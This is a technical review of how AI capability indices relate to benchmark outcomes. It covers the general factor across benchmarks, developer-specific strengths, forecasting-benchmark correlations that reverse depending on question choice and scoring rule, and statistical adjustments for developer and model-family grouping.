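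Suppose two benchmarks have nothing in common except that scores on both rise with release date. Their correlation is then T² / (T² + U²), where T is the standard deviation due to the time trend and U is the standard deviation due to everything else. Let U be 10 points. In a panel that spans many years, T might be 30, which gives a correlation of 0.90. Among models released within a few months of each other, T might be 5, which gives a correlation of 0.20.

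*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covers 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the table of scores is empty, and only 19 models have scores on all five main benchmarks. Across those 19, the first component explained 90% of the variance. When Krakauer subtracted a straight-line time trend from each benchmark and repeated the analysis, most of the common component remained. The first component still explained 77% of the variance, and all ten correlations between the benchmarks stayed positive.

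The "fall" in the title is based on much less data. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, compared with 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. Krakauer attributes the drop to labs beginning to specialise, but in groups of seven, one or two unusual models could account for it.

Krakauer also argues that there are trade-offs between skills, because most correlations between benchmarks turn negative after the first component is removed, with an average of −0.24. However, with five benchmarks of nearly equal weight, the average would be close to −1/4 whatever the models are like. Subtracting the common component leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero, so if some are positive, others have to be negative.

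Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a complete table of scores from a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. It covered 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each of which is a model at one reasoning setting. The first component accounted for 79% of the variance. Zhu also ran a factor analysis, a related method that sets aside the variation peculiar to each benchmark. With three factors extracted, adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. The interval for this change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so it is unclear how much of the general factor is a time trend. Part of the trend is real progress, so it should not be discarded as error.

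### From one dimension to eight

Other analyses disagree more about the number of dimensions. They include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). The table's count for Maimon and colleagues comes from Zhu's summary of their work.

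| Study | Data | Share of the first dimension | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% (77% without the time trend) | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% | 1 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | 1 |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | About half | 1, and a borderline second |
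| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 models, 133 benchmarks | 78–90% in parts of the table without gaps | 2 |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | Scores from many benchmarks | Almost 70% | Up to 3 |
| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | Open LLM Leaderboard | 72% of shared variance in a one-factor fit | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 benchmarks | Not comparable | 8 |

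Much of the disagreement over the number of dimensions comes from how each study counted them. Maimon and colleagues used looser criteria than parallel analysis, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the number that best predicted scores they had withheld.

Zhu shows that two rules can disagree even on the same data. Parallel analysis kept only one dimension. The second component had a size of 0.91, where 1 is the variance of a single benchmark, and it needed to exceed 1.57, a size that only about 5% of random tables of the same shape reach. Zhu then predicted scores on four benchmarks of paid professional work, each from the other 11 benchmarks. A plain average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The factors predicted better than the average with linear methods but worse with tree-based ones, which were less accurate overall. A second dimension can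 evidently carry some information and still be too small to pass a parallel analysis with 96 configurations.

In a larger sample, random components are closer in size, so smaller real ones pass the test. This probably helps explain the five factors on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of thousands of open-weight models. The range of models also matters, because if a panel includes both very weak and very strong models, the gap between them outweighs all other differences.

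In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard to individual questions on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures and preferred one that gives each model a general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark. A structure with only one ability predicted held-out answers less accurately. One with six unrelated abilities predicted them about as well as the preferred structure but did not fit the correlations between benchmarks as closely.

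Hardy and colleagues also divided the variation in scores among its sources. Differences in benchmark difficulty accounted for 43% and contributors for about 9%, more than model architecture (4%) or deployment type (2%), which includes post-training. They define a contributor by the leaderboard's information on where a submission came from, so the category also reflects things like missing documentation. Many submissions are also modified copies of a few base models. For these reasons, the 9% should not be read as the effect of being a particular developer, such as OpenAI or Meta.

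The 9% also covers only differences that apply across all six benchmarks. If one contributor's models are strong in mathematics and weak at following instructions, that pattern is part of the interaction between contributor and benchmark, which accounted for about 4%. This interaction is closer to what a developer profile means here, although the contributors are a very different group of organisations from the makers of frontier models.

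A four-axis version of the ECI illustrates how hard it is to identify dimensions from sparse data. It includes human test-takers as well as models. A single scale cannot represent both, because most people solve nearly all ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than guessing on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. The four axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests.

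Only 6% of the cells in that table had scores, and repeated runs produced different sets of axes. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every axis and that new releases tend to improve on their predecessors. The four-axis version then predicted held-out scores better than a single index did. With three axes, the runs still split between two solutions.

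### Developer profiles in Arena ratings

If developers have different strengths, one would expect these to persist from one model to the next. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, checked this with Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. Their data cover 422 models from 59 organisations, and they focused on eight categories of prompts, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. At each date they took each developer's highest-rated model and split its rating in each category into four parts:

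θ_ik = δ + η_i + γ_k + r_ik

Here θ_ik is the rating of developer i in category k, δ is the overall average, η_i is the developer's general strength and γ_k is the general level of the category. The remainder, r_ik, is positive if the developer does better in that category than expected from its general strength.

Of 104 developer-category pairs, 29 had a remainder with the same sign in every quarter. Anthropic's models were persistently weak in the English category relative to their overall rating, and Cohere's were persistently strong in creative writing. If the signs were coin flips, each pair would have about a 1 in 500 chance of keeping the same sign for ten quarters, so one would expect none of the 104 pairs to do so, or perhaps one. This calculation slightly understates how often chance would produce such runs, because a developer's top model can stay the same from one quarter to the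 next, but 29 is still far more than chance would produce. The other 75 pairs changed sign at least once.

Raman and colleagues also found that some developers had similar profiles. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were both relatively strong in instruction following and long queries, while Google's and Meta's were relatively strong in creative writing and multi-turn conversations. But across all pairs of developers, the average similarity between profiles was −0.048, hardly higher than the −0.051 the researchers got after randomly shuffling the developers within each category.

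OpenAI and Anthropic are alike here but at opposite ends of Epoch AI's second component. This can happen because the two analyses use different tests. None of the eight Arena categories tests computer use or vision, and the Arena ratings depend on which answers people prefer.

Profiles also change as developers work on their weaknesses. When a developer's top model changed, the new model gained more in categories where the old one had been further behind the best rival. An extra 10 points of gap went with an extra 4.8 points of improvement. Noise in the ratings would create some of this pattern, but a test on randomly divided votes put that effect at only about 1 point. Overall, the remainders first grew and then shrank over the period, so developers have recently become less specialised. The narrowing of Claude's gap in mathematics fits this pattern.

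### One underlying ability, or everything at once

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large common component. In the "deep" reading, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" reading, there are many abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of this work at once, and the scores rise together.

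The two readings predict almost the same benchmark scores. Removing the time trend does not distinguish them either, because a company with more money and staff can be ahead on every task in the same month. This limits what one can infer from Krakauer's 77%.

Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI regards this as weak evidence and gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data. Developers would have less reason to buy data for each industry if one ability carried over to everything. But the benefits of training on such data might also carry over widely, and the spending would then be compatible with the deep reading.

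The evidence on model size supports the deep reading. Hardy and colleagues found that general ability rose steadily with the number of parameters, while most benchmark-specific abilities barely changed. The main exception was the ability specific to MMLU-Pro, which tests a lot of factual knowledge. Models with a chat template, a sign of instruction tuning, were 1.82 units higher on the ability specific to instruction following and 1.03 lower on the one specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. These results suggest that scale raises most scores together and post-training then makes them diverge, but they come from comparing existing models, so other differences between the models could contribute.

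*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports a mixture of this kind. It compared models on GSM8K and MathQA, two tests of mathematical word problems. The two rankings differed substantially at first, but became much more alike once every model had received the same kind of training on each task before the test. Differences in preparation seem to have partly hidden a shared ability. Because both tests cover similar mathematics, they cannot show whether that ability extends to vision or office work.

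A better test would check whether scores still followed the general component on an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for. But Epoch AI points out that outsiders do not know what was in the training data, so they cannot tell which benchmarks are unusual for a given model. Benchmarks on which the top models do badly also tend to get more attention, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

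### How priorities enter a composite

Researchers who use an index as an explanatory variable do not have to settle this question, because developers' priorities affect the score under either reading. Suppose that model m from developer d has this score on benchmark b:

s_mb = λ_b g_m + p_db + e_mb

Here g_m is the model's general capability and λ_b is how strongly the benchmark depends on it. The term p_db is the advantage or disadvantage that comes from the developer's priorities, and e_mb is random error. An index that gives each benchmark a weight w_b then equals:

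I_m = g_m Σ w_b λ_b + Σ w_b p_db + Σ w_b e_mb

With many benchmarks, the random errors mostly cancel. The middle term need not cancel, because it depends on whether the publisher gives more weight to the tests on which the developer concentrated. A different set of weights can therefore change the models' ranking. In a purely contingent world, even g_m would consist of the priorities that developers share.

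A developer's priorities matter more when the models in the panel have similar ECI scores. A two-point advantage from those priorities makes little difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Opus 4.6, which are 41 ECI points apart, but it can decide the ranking among frontier models within five points of each other.

Developers' priorities matter most when they affect the outcome as well as the index score, because they are then a confound. For example, heavy training for agentic work will raise a model's score on an index with many agentic tests, and it may also make the model more likely to take unrequested actions on a computer.

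## Correlations across models from many developers

Testing models from many developers costs little and covers a wide range of capability. But the sign of the correlation with an index can depend on which questions researchers ask and how they score the answers. In May 2026, a team at the Forecasting Research Institute reported that more capable models made worse long-range forecasts of a game's simulated world. In November, mostly the same team used the same game and reported that more capable models made better forecasts.

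### Forecasts of a simulated world

The game is FreeCiv, an open-source relative of Civilization, in which computer-controlled civilizations compete for land and cities. Merrill and colleagues gave each of 28 models a written report on a game up to turn 60. The models then forecast six quantities for each civilization: treasury, territory, population, number of cities, number of technologies and overall score. The games were newly generated, so no model could have seen the outcomes in training. The forecasts covered seven horizons, every 30 turns from turn 90 to turn 270 (see the benchmark paper, *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026). Models answered with five percentiles. For example, a 90th percentile of 400 means that the model assigns a 10% chance to a value above 400.

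The correlation (ρ) between the ECI and forecast quality was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest (95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02).

At the longest horizon, the correlation varied by quantity. It was −0.46 for treasury, −0.36 for territory, and only about −0.1 for population and number of cities, but +0.12 for overall score and +0.22 for technologies. Civilizations in this game cannot lose technologies, whereas treasuries fell by more than 40% from their peak in 91% of cases. For the four quantities that often fall, the change came mainly from the upper percentiles of the forecasts. The correlation for the 90th percentile went from +0.78 to −0.57, while the correlation for the 10th stayed fairly flat. More capable models raised their upper percentiles to follow the growth they saw, which made their forecasts worse when the growth ended.

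Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in old measles data. They showed models 12 weeks of unlabelled case counts from a US state, beginning at the late-summer low. Across 1,339 state-seasons between 1928 and 1962, ρ fell from +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.42 at 16 weeks (interval −0.70 to −0.03). It was also negative for COVID-19 (−0.54), US house prices (−0.67) and hyperinflation (−0.59), but the researchers chose those episodes because growth had ended in a reversal. In recent influenza data, where cases climb less steeply, ρ was +0.14.

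These correlations partly reflect how models extend a bare list of numbers. When the researchers added one sentence saying the series described a communicable disease, the measles correlation at 20 weeks weakened from −0.50 to −0.08 among the 23 models with enough usable answers. Naming the country and start date turned the COVID-19 correlation positive. Naming the episode made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models questioned about these crises nearly always recognised them.

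### One threshold or all of them

The negative correlations also depend on the scoring rule. For a yes-or-no question, forecasters often use the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Scores range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

For forecasts of a number, Merrill and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It is equivalent to asking "will the number be above z?" for every possible threshold z and adding up the Brier scores:

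CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here y is the actual number and F(z) is the forecast probability that the number will be z or less. The term 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 when z is at least y, and 0 otherwise. CRPS is in the same units as the forecast, such as cases, and has no upper limit.

In this invented example, two models forecast an outbreak that turns out to have 200 cases:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
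| Chance of 80 cases | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of 200 cases | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of 2,000 cases | 0% | 30% |
| Brier score for "more than 100 cases?" | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| CRPS | 30 | 163 |

Model B does much better at the threshold of 100, because it gave a 90% chance to something that happened. It does much worse on CRPS, because at every threshold between 200 and 2,000 it gave a 30% chance to something that did not happen. Each of these 1,800 thresholds adds only 0.09, but together they add 162.

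The real forecasts showed a similar pattern. For the four quantities that often fall, Merrill and colleagues used the percentiles that models had already given to calculate the probability each forecast implied for a single threshold, the median outcome. For the same models, forecasts and outcomes, ρ was −0.51 with CRPS and +0.50 with the Brier score at that threshold. Capable models also did better on questions that were yes-or-no from the start, for which Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 across 30 models in their June paper.

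The Brier correlation was also positive at thresholds other than the median. On the measles forecasts for 16 weeks ahead, the researchers tried nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes, and the correlation ranged from +0.28 to +0.55. The CRPS correlation was −0.40. This suggests that the extra penalty for capable models comes mostly from thresholds higher than almost any real outbreak, like those between 200 and 2,000 in the example.

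A small number of forecasts may therefore account for much of the result. At 16 weeks the three Mistral models had average CRPS values of roughly 390 to 420 cases, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a Grok 4.1 model each averaged more than 100,000. Such large averages must include some extremely high forecasts. Yet the typical forecast was too low. Averaged over the models, 79% of outcomes were above the 90th percentile, compared with 10% for a well-calibrated forecaster. Merrill and colleagues attribute the result to upper percentiles that are too high in routine seasons, which is hard to reconcile with the 79% unless a minority of enormous overshoots dominates the averages. Ranking models by their median CRPS over seasons would show whether the capable ones also do worse in an ordinary season.

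Both scoring rules reward honest forecasts, so the choice between them depends on the use. A hospital deciding only whether to open one more ward cares about a single threshold. If a hospital orders supplies in proportion to the forecast, a large overestimate is expensive.

### Why the November correlations were positive

In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) published a much larger benchmark, also under the title *ForecastBench-Sim*. It uses FreeCiv and adds Micropolis, an open-source version of SimCity, and Starsim, which models epidemics. They tested 24 models with ECI values from 130.5 to 162.5, and all nine correlations were positive.

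| Simulator | What models forecast | ρ with the ECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropolis | Events with a probability of 5–95% | 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| | Rare events | 0.75 | 0.48 to 0.87 |
| | Numbers | 0.82 | 0.56 to 0.92 |
| Starsim | New infections | 0.75 | 0.49 to 0.88 |
| | New infections after a vaccination campaign | 0.67 | 0.34 to 0.85 |
| FreeCiv | Numbers | 0.59 | 0.22 to 0.82 |
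| | Events, after learning one new fact | 0.38 | 0.01 to 0.65 |
| | Rare events | 0.34 | −0.09 to 0.67 |
| | Events with a probability of 5–95% | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 |

Lee and colleagues also combined the nine sets of scores into one skill estimate per model, which correlated with the ECI at 0.86 (interval 0.69 to 0.93). This is higher than any of the nine separate correlations, partly because combining scores cancels some of their noise.

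The 0.59 for numbers in FreeCiv is the result to compare with the May result. The November paper does not discuss the earlier reversal, so readers have to look for the reason in the two designs.

| | Merrill and colleagues, May | Lee and colleagues, November |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 28, ECI 114–155 | 24, ECI 130.5–162.5 |
| Forecast horizons | Turns 90 to 270 | Turns 90 to 210 |
| Outcomes | One continuation of each game | 1,000 continuations of each game |
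| Questions about numbers | Six quantities, including treasury | Mostly counts of events and technologies, no treasury |
| ρ at turn 210 | −0.36 | +0.49 |

In May the correlation was already negative at turn 210, the last turn in the November design, so the shorter horizons do not explain the contrast. The +0.49 in the table comes from the scores that Lee and colleagues list for each model at turn 210.

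The newer models do not explain it either. Without the seven November models with an ECI above 155, the correlation over all horizons is +0.61 for the remaining 17. For the nine models in both panels it is +0.53, though nine is a small sample.

Both papers use CRPS for these questions. In November, Lee and colleagues subtracted the score that the true distribution of outcomes would get, but this amount is the same for every model, so the ranking doesn't change. The 1,000 continuations could matter more, because in May there were only 11 games, each with a single outcome. If several civilizations happened to collapse in those games, models that had forecast growth would have scored worse than their forecasts deserved. Averaging over 1,000 continuations removes most of this luck.

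The largest difference is in the questions. Of the 300 questions about numbers in November, 240 ask for a count of technologies or of events such as city captures, which cannot fall as the game continues. Another 15 ask for the overall score. Only 45 concern territory, population or number of cities, and none concern treasury, which had the most negative correlation in May. The November questions therefore resemble the ones on which capable models had already done better.

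The direction of the models' errors fits this explanation. At turn 210, 55.8% of FreeCiv outcomes were above the models' 75th percentile, when at most 25% should have been. If most quantities grow more than models forecast, raising the upper percentiles improves a model's score, whereas in May it made scores worse. The change in questions is probably the main reason for the contrast, although only a test of the same models on both sets of questions could confirm it.

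Starsim's epidemics grow quickly and then fade, as measles did, but its prompts differ in ways that weaken it as a counterexample. Its reports include the type of epidemic and the transmission probability. The forecasts are also of total new infections in a population of 5,000, so the total cannot fall and sensible forecasts have an obvious ceiling. The measles prompts included neither a label nor a population size. Lee and colleagues add that the measles test is not a random sample of forecasting situations, because the researchers used each complete season to place the forecast before its peak.

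Forecasts can be poor even when the correlation is positive. On the FreeCiv numbers, every model did worse than a simple rule that adds the typical change from the other games to a civilization's current value. The rule's error was 0.070, and the best model's was 0.402.

FreeCiv also shows how much a ranking can depend on the type of question. The models that did best on rare events tended to do worst on events of middling probability (the two rankings had a correlation of −0.70). Some models gave low probabilities to almost everything, which is accurate only for rare events.

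The developer seems to matter too. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet 5 ranked 12th, 13th and 19th of 24 models on FreeCiv, although all three are among the seven models with the highest ECI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which have ECI values in the same range, ranked first and third.

### Preferences, herding and demand

The 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences* come from ten developers and have AA Index scores from 12 (Llama 3.1 8B) to 57 (GPT-5.4). In one experiment, models chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other, and then had to do the one they had chosen. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues.

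Most models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, and the gap between tedious and creative tasks grew with the AA Index. The trend was weakest when the Gemini models were excluded, with a Pearson correlation of 0.49 (p = 0.05) and a Spearman correlation of 0.40 (p = 0.11). The researchers prefer the Pearson figure because it takes the size of differences into account. The Spearman figure, which uses only ranks, is safer because equal differences on the AA Index may not reflect equal differences in capability.

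The same study found that preferences become more coherent as the index rises. It measured incoherence by how often three options form a cycle, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triplets. Several models strongly tended to pick an option because of its position in the prompt. Since the order was random, such a model would look incoherent even if its preferences did not conflict. The rise in coherence could therefore mean that stronger models have more settled preferences, or only that their choices depend more on the content of the options.

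In models that do not reason before answering, the tedium trend came from choosing shorter tedious tasks, while in reasoning models it also came from choosing longer creative ones. Reasoning models tend to score higher on the index, so part of a trend with capability may reflect a difference between the two types of model.

An October 2026 study of herding, the tendency to follow what others choose, has an even sharper division between its reasoning models, which average 32.0 on the index, and its other models, which average 11.4. Because of this gap, any difference in herding between the two types would produce a correlation with the index across the whole panel, even if capability had no influence within either type. A researcher would need weak reasoning models and strong models without reasoning to separate the effect of capability from that of reasoning, but developers release few of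 either.

When the outcome is demand, as in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, prices complicate the comparison. A developer can charge more for a better model, and the higher price puts some customers off, so a plain correlation between capability and demand combines the effects of capability and price. Release date is another confound, since customers may switch to a newer version simply because the developer makes it the default.

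### How much a small panel can establish

These studies collect a lot of data on few models. At the longest horizon, Merrill and colleagues scored more than 9,000 forecasts from 28 models on about 330 questions. But they calculated ρ from 28 pairs of numbers, each a model's ECI and its average score. Adding questions would make the averages more precise without increasing the number of pairs.

If an index and an outcome are unrelated, their correlation ρ still varies by chance around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1) for n models. For 28 models this is 0.19. Using ten times as many questions would not change this, but using 109 models would halve it. The table gives the weakest correlation that is significant at the usual 5% level.

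| Models in the panel | Weakest significant ρ, in either direction |
|---|---|
| 4 | None |
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.79 |
| 20 | About 0.45 |
| 28 | About 0.37 |

Most of the intervals in this section come from a bootstrap. To get the interval for the ρ of −0.42, Merrill and colleagues drew at random 28 times from their 28 models, putting each model back after drawing it. A typical sample drawn this way contains about 18 different models, some of them more than once. They calculated ρ for the sample, repeated the procedure 10,000 times, and reported the range of the middle 95% of the results. The interval shows how much ρ depends on which models happened to be in the panel.

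Lee and colleagues bootstrapped the models and the simulated outcomes separately. For their combined score, resampling the models gave an interval from 0.69 to 0.93. Resampling the outcomes gave 0.86 to 0.86, because averaging over 1,000 continuations of each game or epidemic removed almost all the random variation. Nearly all the uncertainty they measured therefore came from the choice of models.

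A bootstrap over models leaves out other sources of error. It keeps the questions fixed, so it could not have shown in May that different FreeCiv questions might reverse the sign. It also treats models from the same release group as independent draws, which usually makes the interval too narrow.

For very small panels, a permutation test is more reliable. It calculates the share of all possible assignments of index scores to models that give a correlation at least as strong as the observed one. Five models have 120 possible assignments, but four have only 24. With four models, even a perfect correlation has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, because one assignment puts the models in the same order as the outcome and another puts them in the reverse order.

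SAEScientist-Bench, for example, has a ρ of 1.0 across four models. That is the strongest possible correlation, but with only four models it is not significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. A one-sided test would give a p-value of 1/24, or 0.042, but it would be justified only if the researchers had committed to the direction beforehand. A fifth model that kept the ranking perfect would lower the two-sided p-value to 2/120, or 0.017.

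A bootstrap would be misleading here. If two variables rank four models in the same order, they also rank any selection of those models in the same order, so every draw with at least two different models gives a ρ of 1. The interval would run from 1 to 1 and suggest complete certainty.

### Choosing a model and explaining its behaviour

A correlation across developers is useful to someone choosing among existing models. In the November results, the ECI correlated at 0.89 across 18 of the models with results on FutureEval, a forecasting leaderboard run by the prediction platform Metaculus. This suggests that someone who needs a model for forecasting, but has no forecasting scores to compare, could reasonably pick one with a high ECI.

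The index is better at separating strong models from weak ones than at ordering models that are close together. Lee and colleagues tried 11 versions of the Micropolis prompts, and the correlation with the ECI stayed between 0.64 and 0.86, but individual models moved by up to 13 places out of 24. The index is also useful for choosing a model only when the task is similar. For long-range forecasts of unlabelled case counts where every overshoot is penalized, the May results support the opposite choice.

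What happens when a developer makes its next model more capable depends on what caused the correlation. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that their correlation across developers cannot by itself identify the cause. If the cause were a post-training method that the leading companies happen to share, a developer that changed that method could raise its model's ECI without making the forecasts worse.

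## Statistical adjustment for developer and for related models

A developer can distort the correlation between an index and an outcome only if its models differ from other companies' models on both. Developers clearly differ in their models' index scores, and they also differ in their models' behaviour. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games from economics, including the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

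In games of this kind, Anthropic's four larger models cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 53.7%, and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%. The developer hardly mattered for other outcomes. In games where both players gain by making matching choices, every model coordinated between 62% and 85% of the time. Researchers therefore have to check for developer differences separately for each outcome.

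The developer is also a much tighter group in some companies than in others. Affonso compared the wording of the models' reasoning using silhouette scores:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a text's average distance to texts from the same developer, and b is the same average for texts from the nearest other developer. A score near 1 means a developer's texts form a tight, separate cluster, and a negative score means a text is closer to another developer's cluster than to its own. The overall score was 0.001, so developers were barely separable. But Anthropic's models averaged 0.48, while the OpenAI models in the main comparison scored between −0.54 and −0.68. Without Anthropic, texts from different developers were no further apart than texts from the same developer.

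These scores are based on the words the models used in their reasoning, so they do not directly measure how similar the models' choices were. The cooperation rates are also hard to compare, because the nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, such as always defecting, while the other 16 also played each other. Anthropic's two Haiku models, which cooperated about 40% of the time, were among the 16, so different opponents could explain part of the 30-point gap between them and the larger Claude models.

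### A trend that reverses within every developer

In this invented example, differences between three developers reverse the trend found within each of them:

| Developer | Index | Outcome | Index minus developer's mean | Outcome minus developer's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 30 | −5 | +2 |
| A | 125 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 130 | 26 | +5 | −2 |
| B | 135 | 45 | −5 | +2 |
| B | 140 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
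| B | 145 | 41 | +5 | −2 |
| C | 150 | 60 | −5 | +2 |
| C | 155 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 160 | 56 | +5 | −2 |

Across all nine models, the outcome rises by 0.86 per index point, and the Spearman correlation is +0.80. Within each developer, the outcome falls by 0.4 per index point, and the correlation is −1. B's models average 15 points higher than A's on both measures, and C's average 15 points higher than B's. The overall trend is positive because these differences between developers outweigh the decline within each one.

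A regression with developer fixed effects gives each developer its own baseline. For model i of developer d, it assumes:

y_id = a_d + βx_id + e_id

The index score is x, the outcome is y, and β is the slope of interest. The baseline a_d covers everything that raises or lowers the outcome equally for all of a developer's models, and e_id is what remains. Averaging over the developer's models gives:

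ȳ_d = a_d + βx̄_d + ē_d

The baseline is the same in both equations, so it disappears when we subtract the second from the first:

y_id − ȳ_d = β(x_id − x̄_d) + (e_id − ē_d)

This is why the method can remove influences that nobody has measured, such as a company's taste for cautious answers. The estimated slope is then:

β̂ = Σ(x_id − x̄_d)(y_id − ȳ_d) / Σ(x_id − x̄_d)²

Each of the three developers in the example adds (−5)(2) + (0)(0) + (5)(−2) = −20 to the numerator and 25 + 0 + 25 = 50 to the denominator, so the estimate is −60/150 = −0.4.

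The pooled slope is an average of the slope between developers and the slope within them, weighted by their shares of the variation in the index. The slope between developers' averages is 1, with a weight of 90%, and the slope within developers is −0.4, with a weight of 10%. The pooled slope is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 0.86. A researcher who reports only this slope is mostly comparing developers.

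Two other common checks would miss the reversal. One is leave-one-developer-out, which repeats the analysis excluding each developer in turn. The other keeps only one model per developer.

| Analysis of the nine invented models | Slope |
|---|---|
| All models | +0.86 |
| Without A | +0.68 |
| Without B | +0.90 |
| Without C | +0.68 |
| Only each developer's highest-scoring model | +1.00 |
| Developer fixed effects | −0.40 |

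Leaving out one developer at a time shows whether a result depends on a single company, but it cannot remove a confound that affects all of them. Keeping one model per developer addresses duplication, but it discards every comparison within a company and leaves only comparisons between developers, which also differ in other ways. Of these three methods, only developer fixed effects estimate the slope within developers.

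### Mixed models

Fixed effects estimate a separate baseline for each developer, even one with few models. A mixed model treats the baselines as draws from a common distribution and estimates how widely they vary. It can also handle several kinds of grouping at once, which is useful when the data contain many answers from each model.

Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, used one to study school mathematics problems in 15 languages. Their explanatory variable was the number of parameters rather than an index, but the grouping problem is the same. In simplified form, their model is:

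log-odds(correct) = effects of size, reasoning and language + u_family + u_model + u_variant + u_language + u_problem + u_model×language

Each u is a random effect, a shift shared by all answers in a group. The family term represents what related models share, such as training data and post-training. Enevoldsen and colleagues include it partly so that many models from one family do not count as independent observations.

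The family term varied more than any other random effect, with a standard deviation of 1.31 in log-odds across nine families. A shift of one standard deviation would take a model from 50% correct to 79%. By the paper's estimate of the effect of size, that shift has about the same effect as having 2.6 times as many parameters.

A family can also differ in how fast its models improve. For Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, the outcome was whether models answered exam questions correctly in the original language and in English. This analysis used only questions whose answers do not depend on the region. The part of their model that concerns size is:

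log-odds(correct) = β₀ + b₀,f + (β₁ + b₁,f) log P + other terms

P is the number of parameters and f is the family. The random intercept b₀,f moves a family's line up or down, and the random slope b₁,f makes it steeper or flatter. The slopes ranged from 0.08 for the Swiss family Apertus to 0.57 for Google's Gemma. The average slope was 0.43, with a credible interval from 0.14 to 0.73. The interval is wide even though the benchmark has more than 220,000 questions, because only six families provide slopes. Romanou and colleagues warn that the intervals would be too narrow without the grouping terms.

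In both studies, most families include models of several sizes. A mixed model is riskier when the index itself differs a lot between developers, because a simple random intercept assumes that developers' baselines are unrelated to their index scores. In the invented example they are closely related. The three lines have baselines of 78, 99 and 120, in the same order as the developers' capability. With m models per developer, the estimated slope is:

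β̂ = (W_xy + φB_xy) / (W_xx + φB_xx), where φ = σ² / (σ² + mτ²)

W_xy and W_xx are the sums from the fixed-effects estimate, here −60 and 150. B_xy and B_xx are the corresponding sums for the developers' averages, here both 1,350. The variance of the baselines is τ², and the variance of the remaining error is σ². The formula gives the pooled slope of +0.86 when φ is 1 and the fixed-effects slope of −0.4 when φ is 0. If the data were noisier, so that τ² was only three times σ², then with three models per developer φ would be 0.1 and the slope would be +0.26, which still has the wrong sign.

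A standard remedy is to add each developer's average index score as a second explanatory variable. The coefficient on a model's own score then reflects only differences between models from the same developer, and the other advantages of the mixed model remain.

### How many models a panel is worth

Even if developers do not bias the slope, it is less certain than the size of the panel suggests, because some of the models are related. If a training method makes one Claude model forecast badly, it probably affects the next Claude model too, so the second poor result partly repeats the first. An ordinary significance test would treat the two results as independent evidence.

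The Moulton approximation estimates how much this inflates the variance of a pooled slope:

inflation ≈ 1 + (m − 1) · ICC_x · ICC_e

The number of models in each group is m. An intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike the members of a group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than models from different groups and 1 if they are identical. ICC_x is the ICC of the index, and ICC_e is the ICC of the part of the outcome that the index does not explain.

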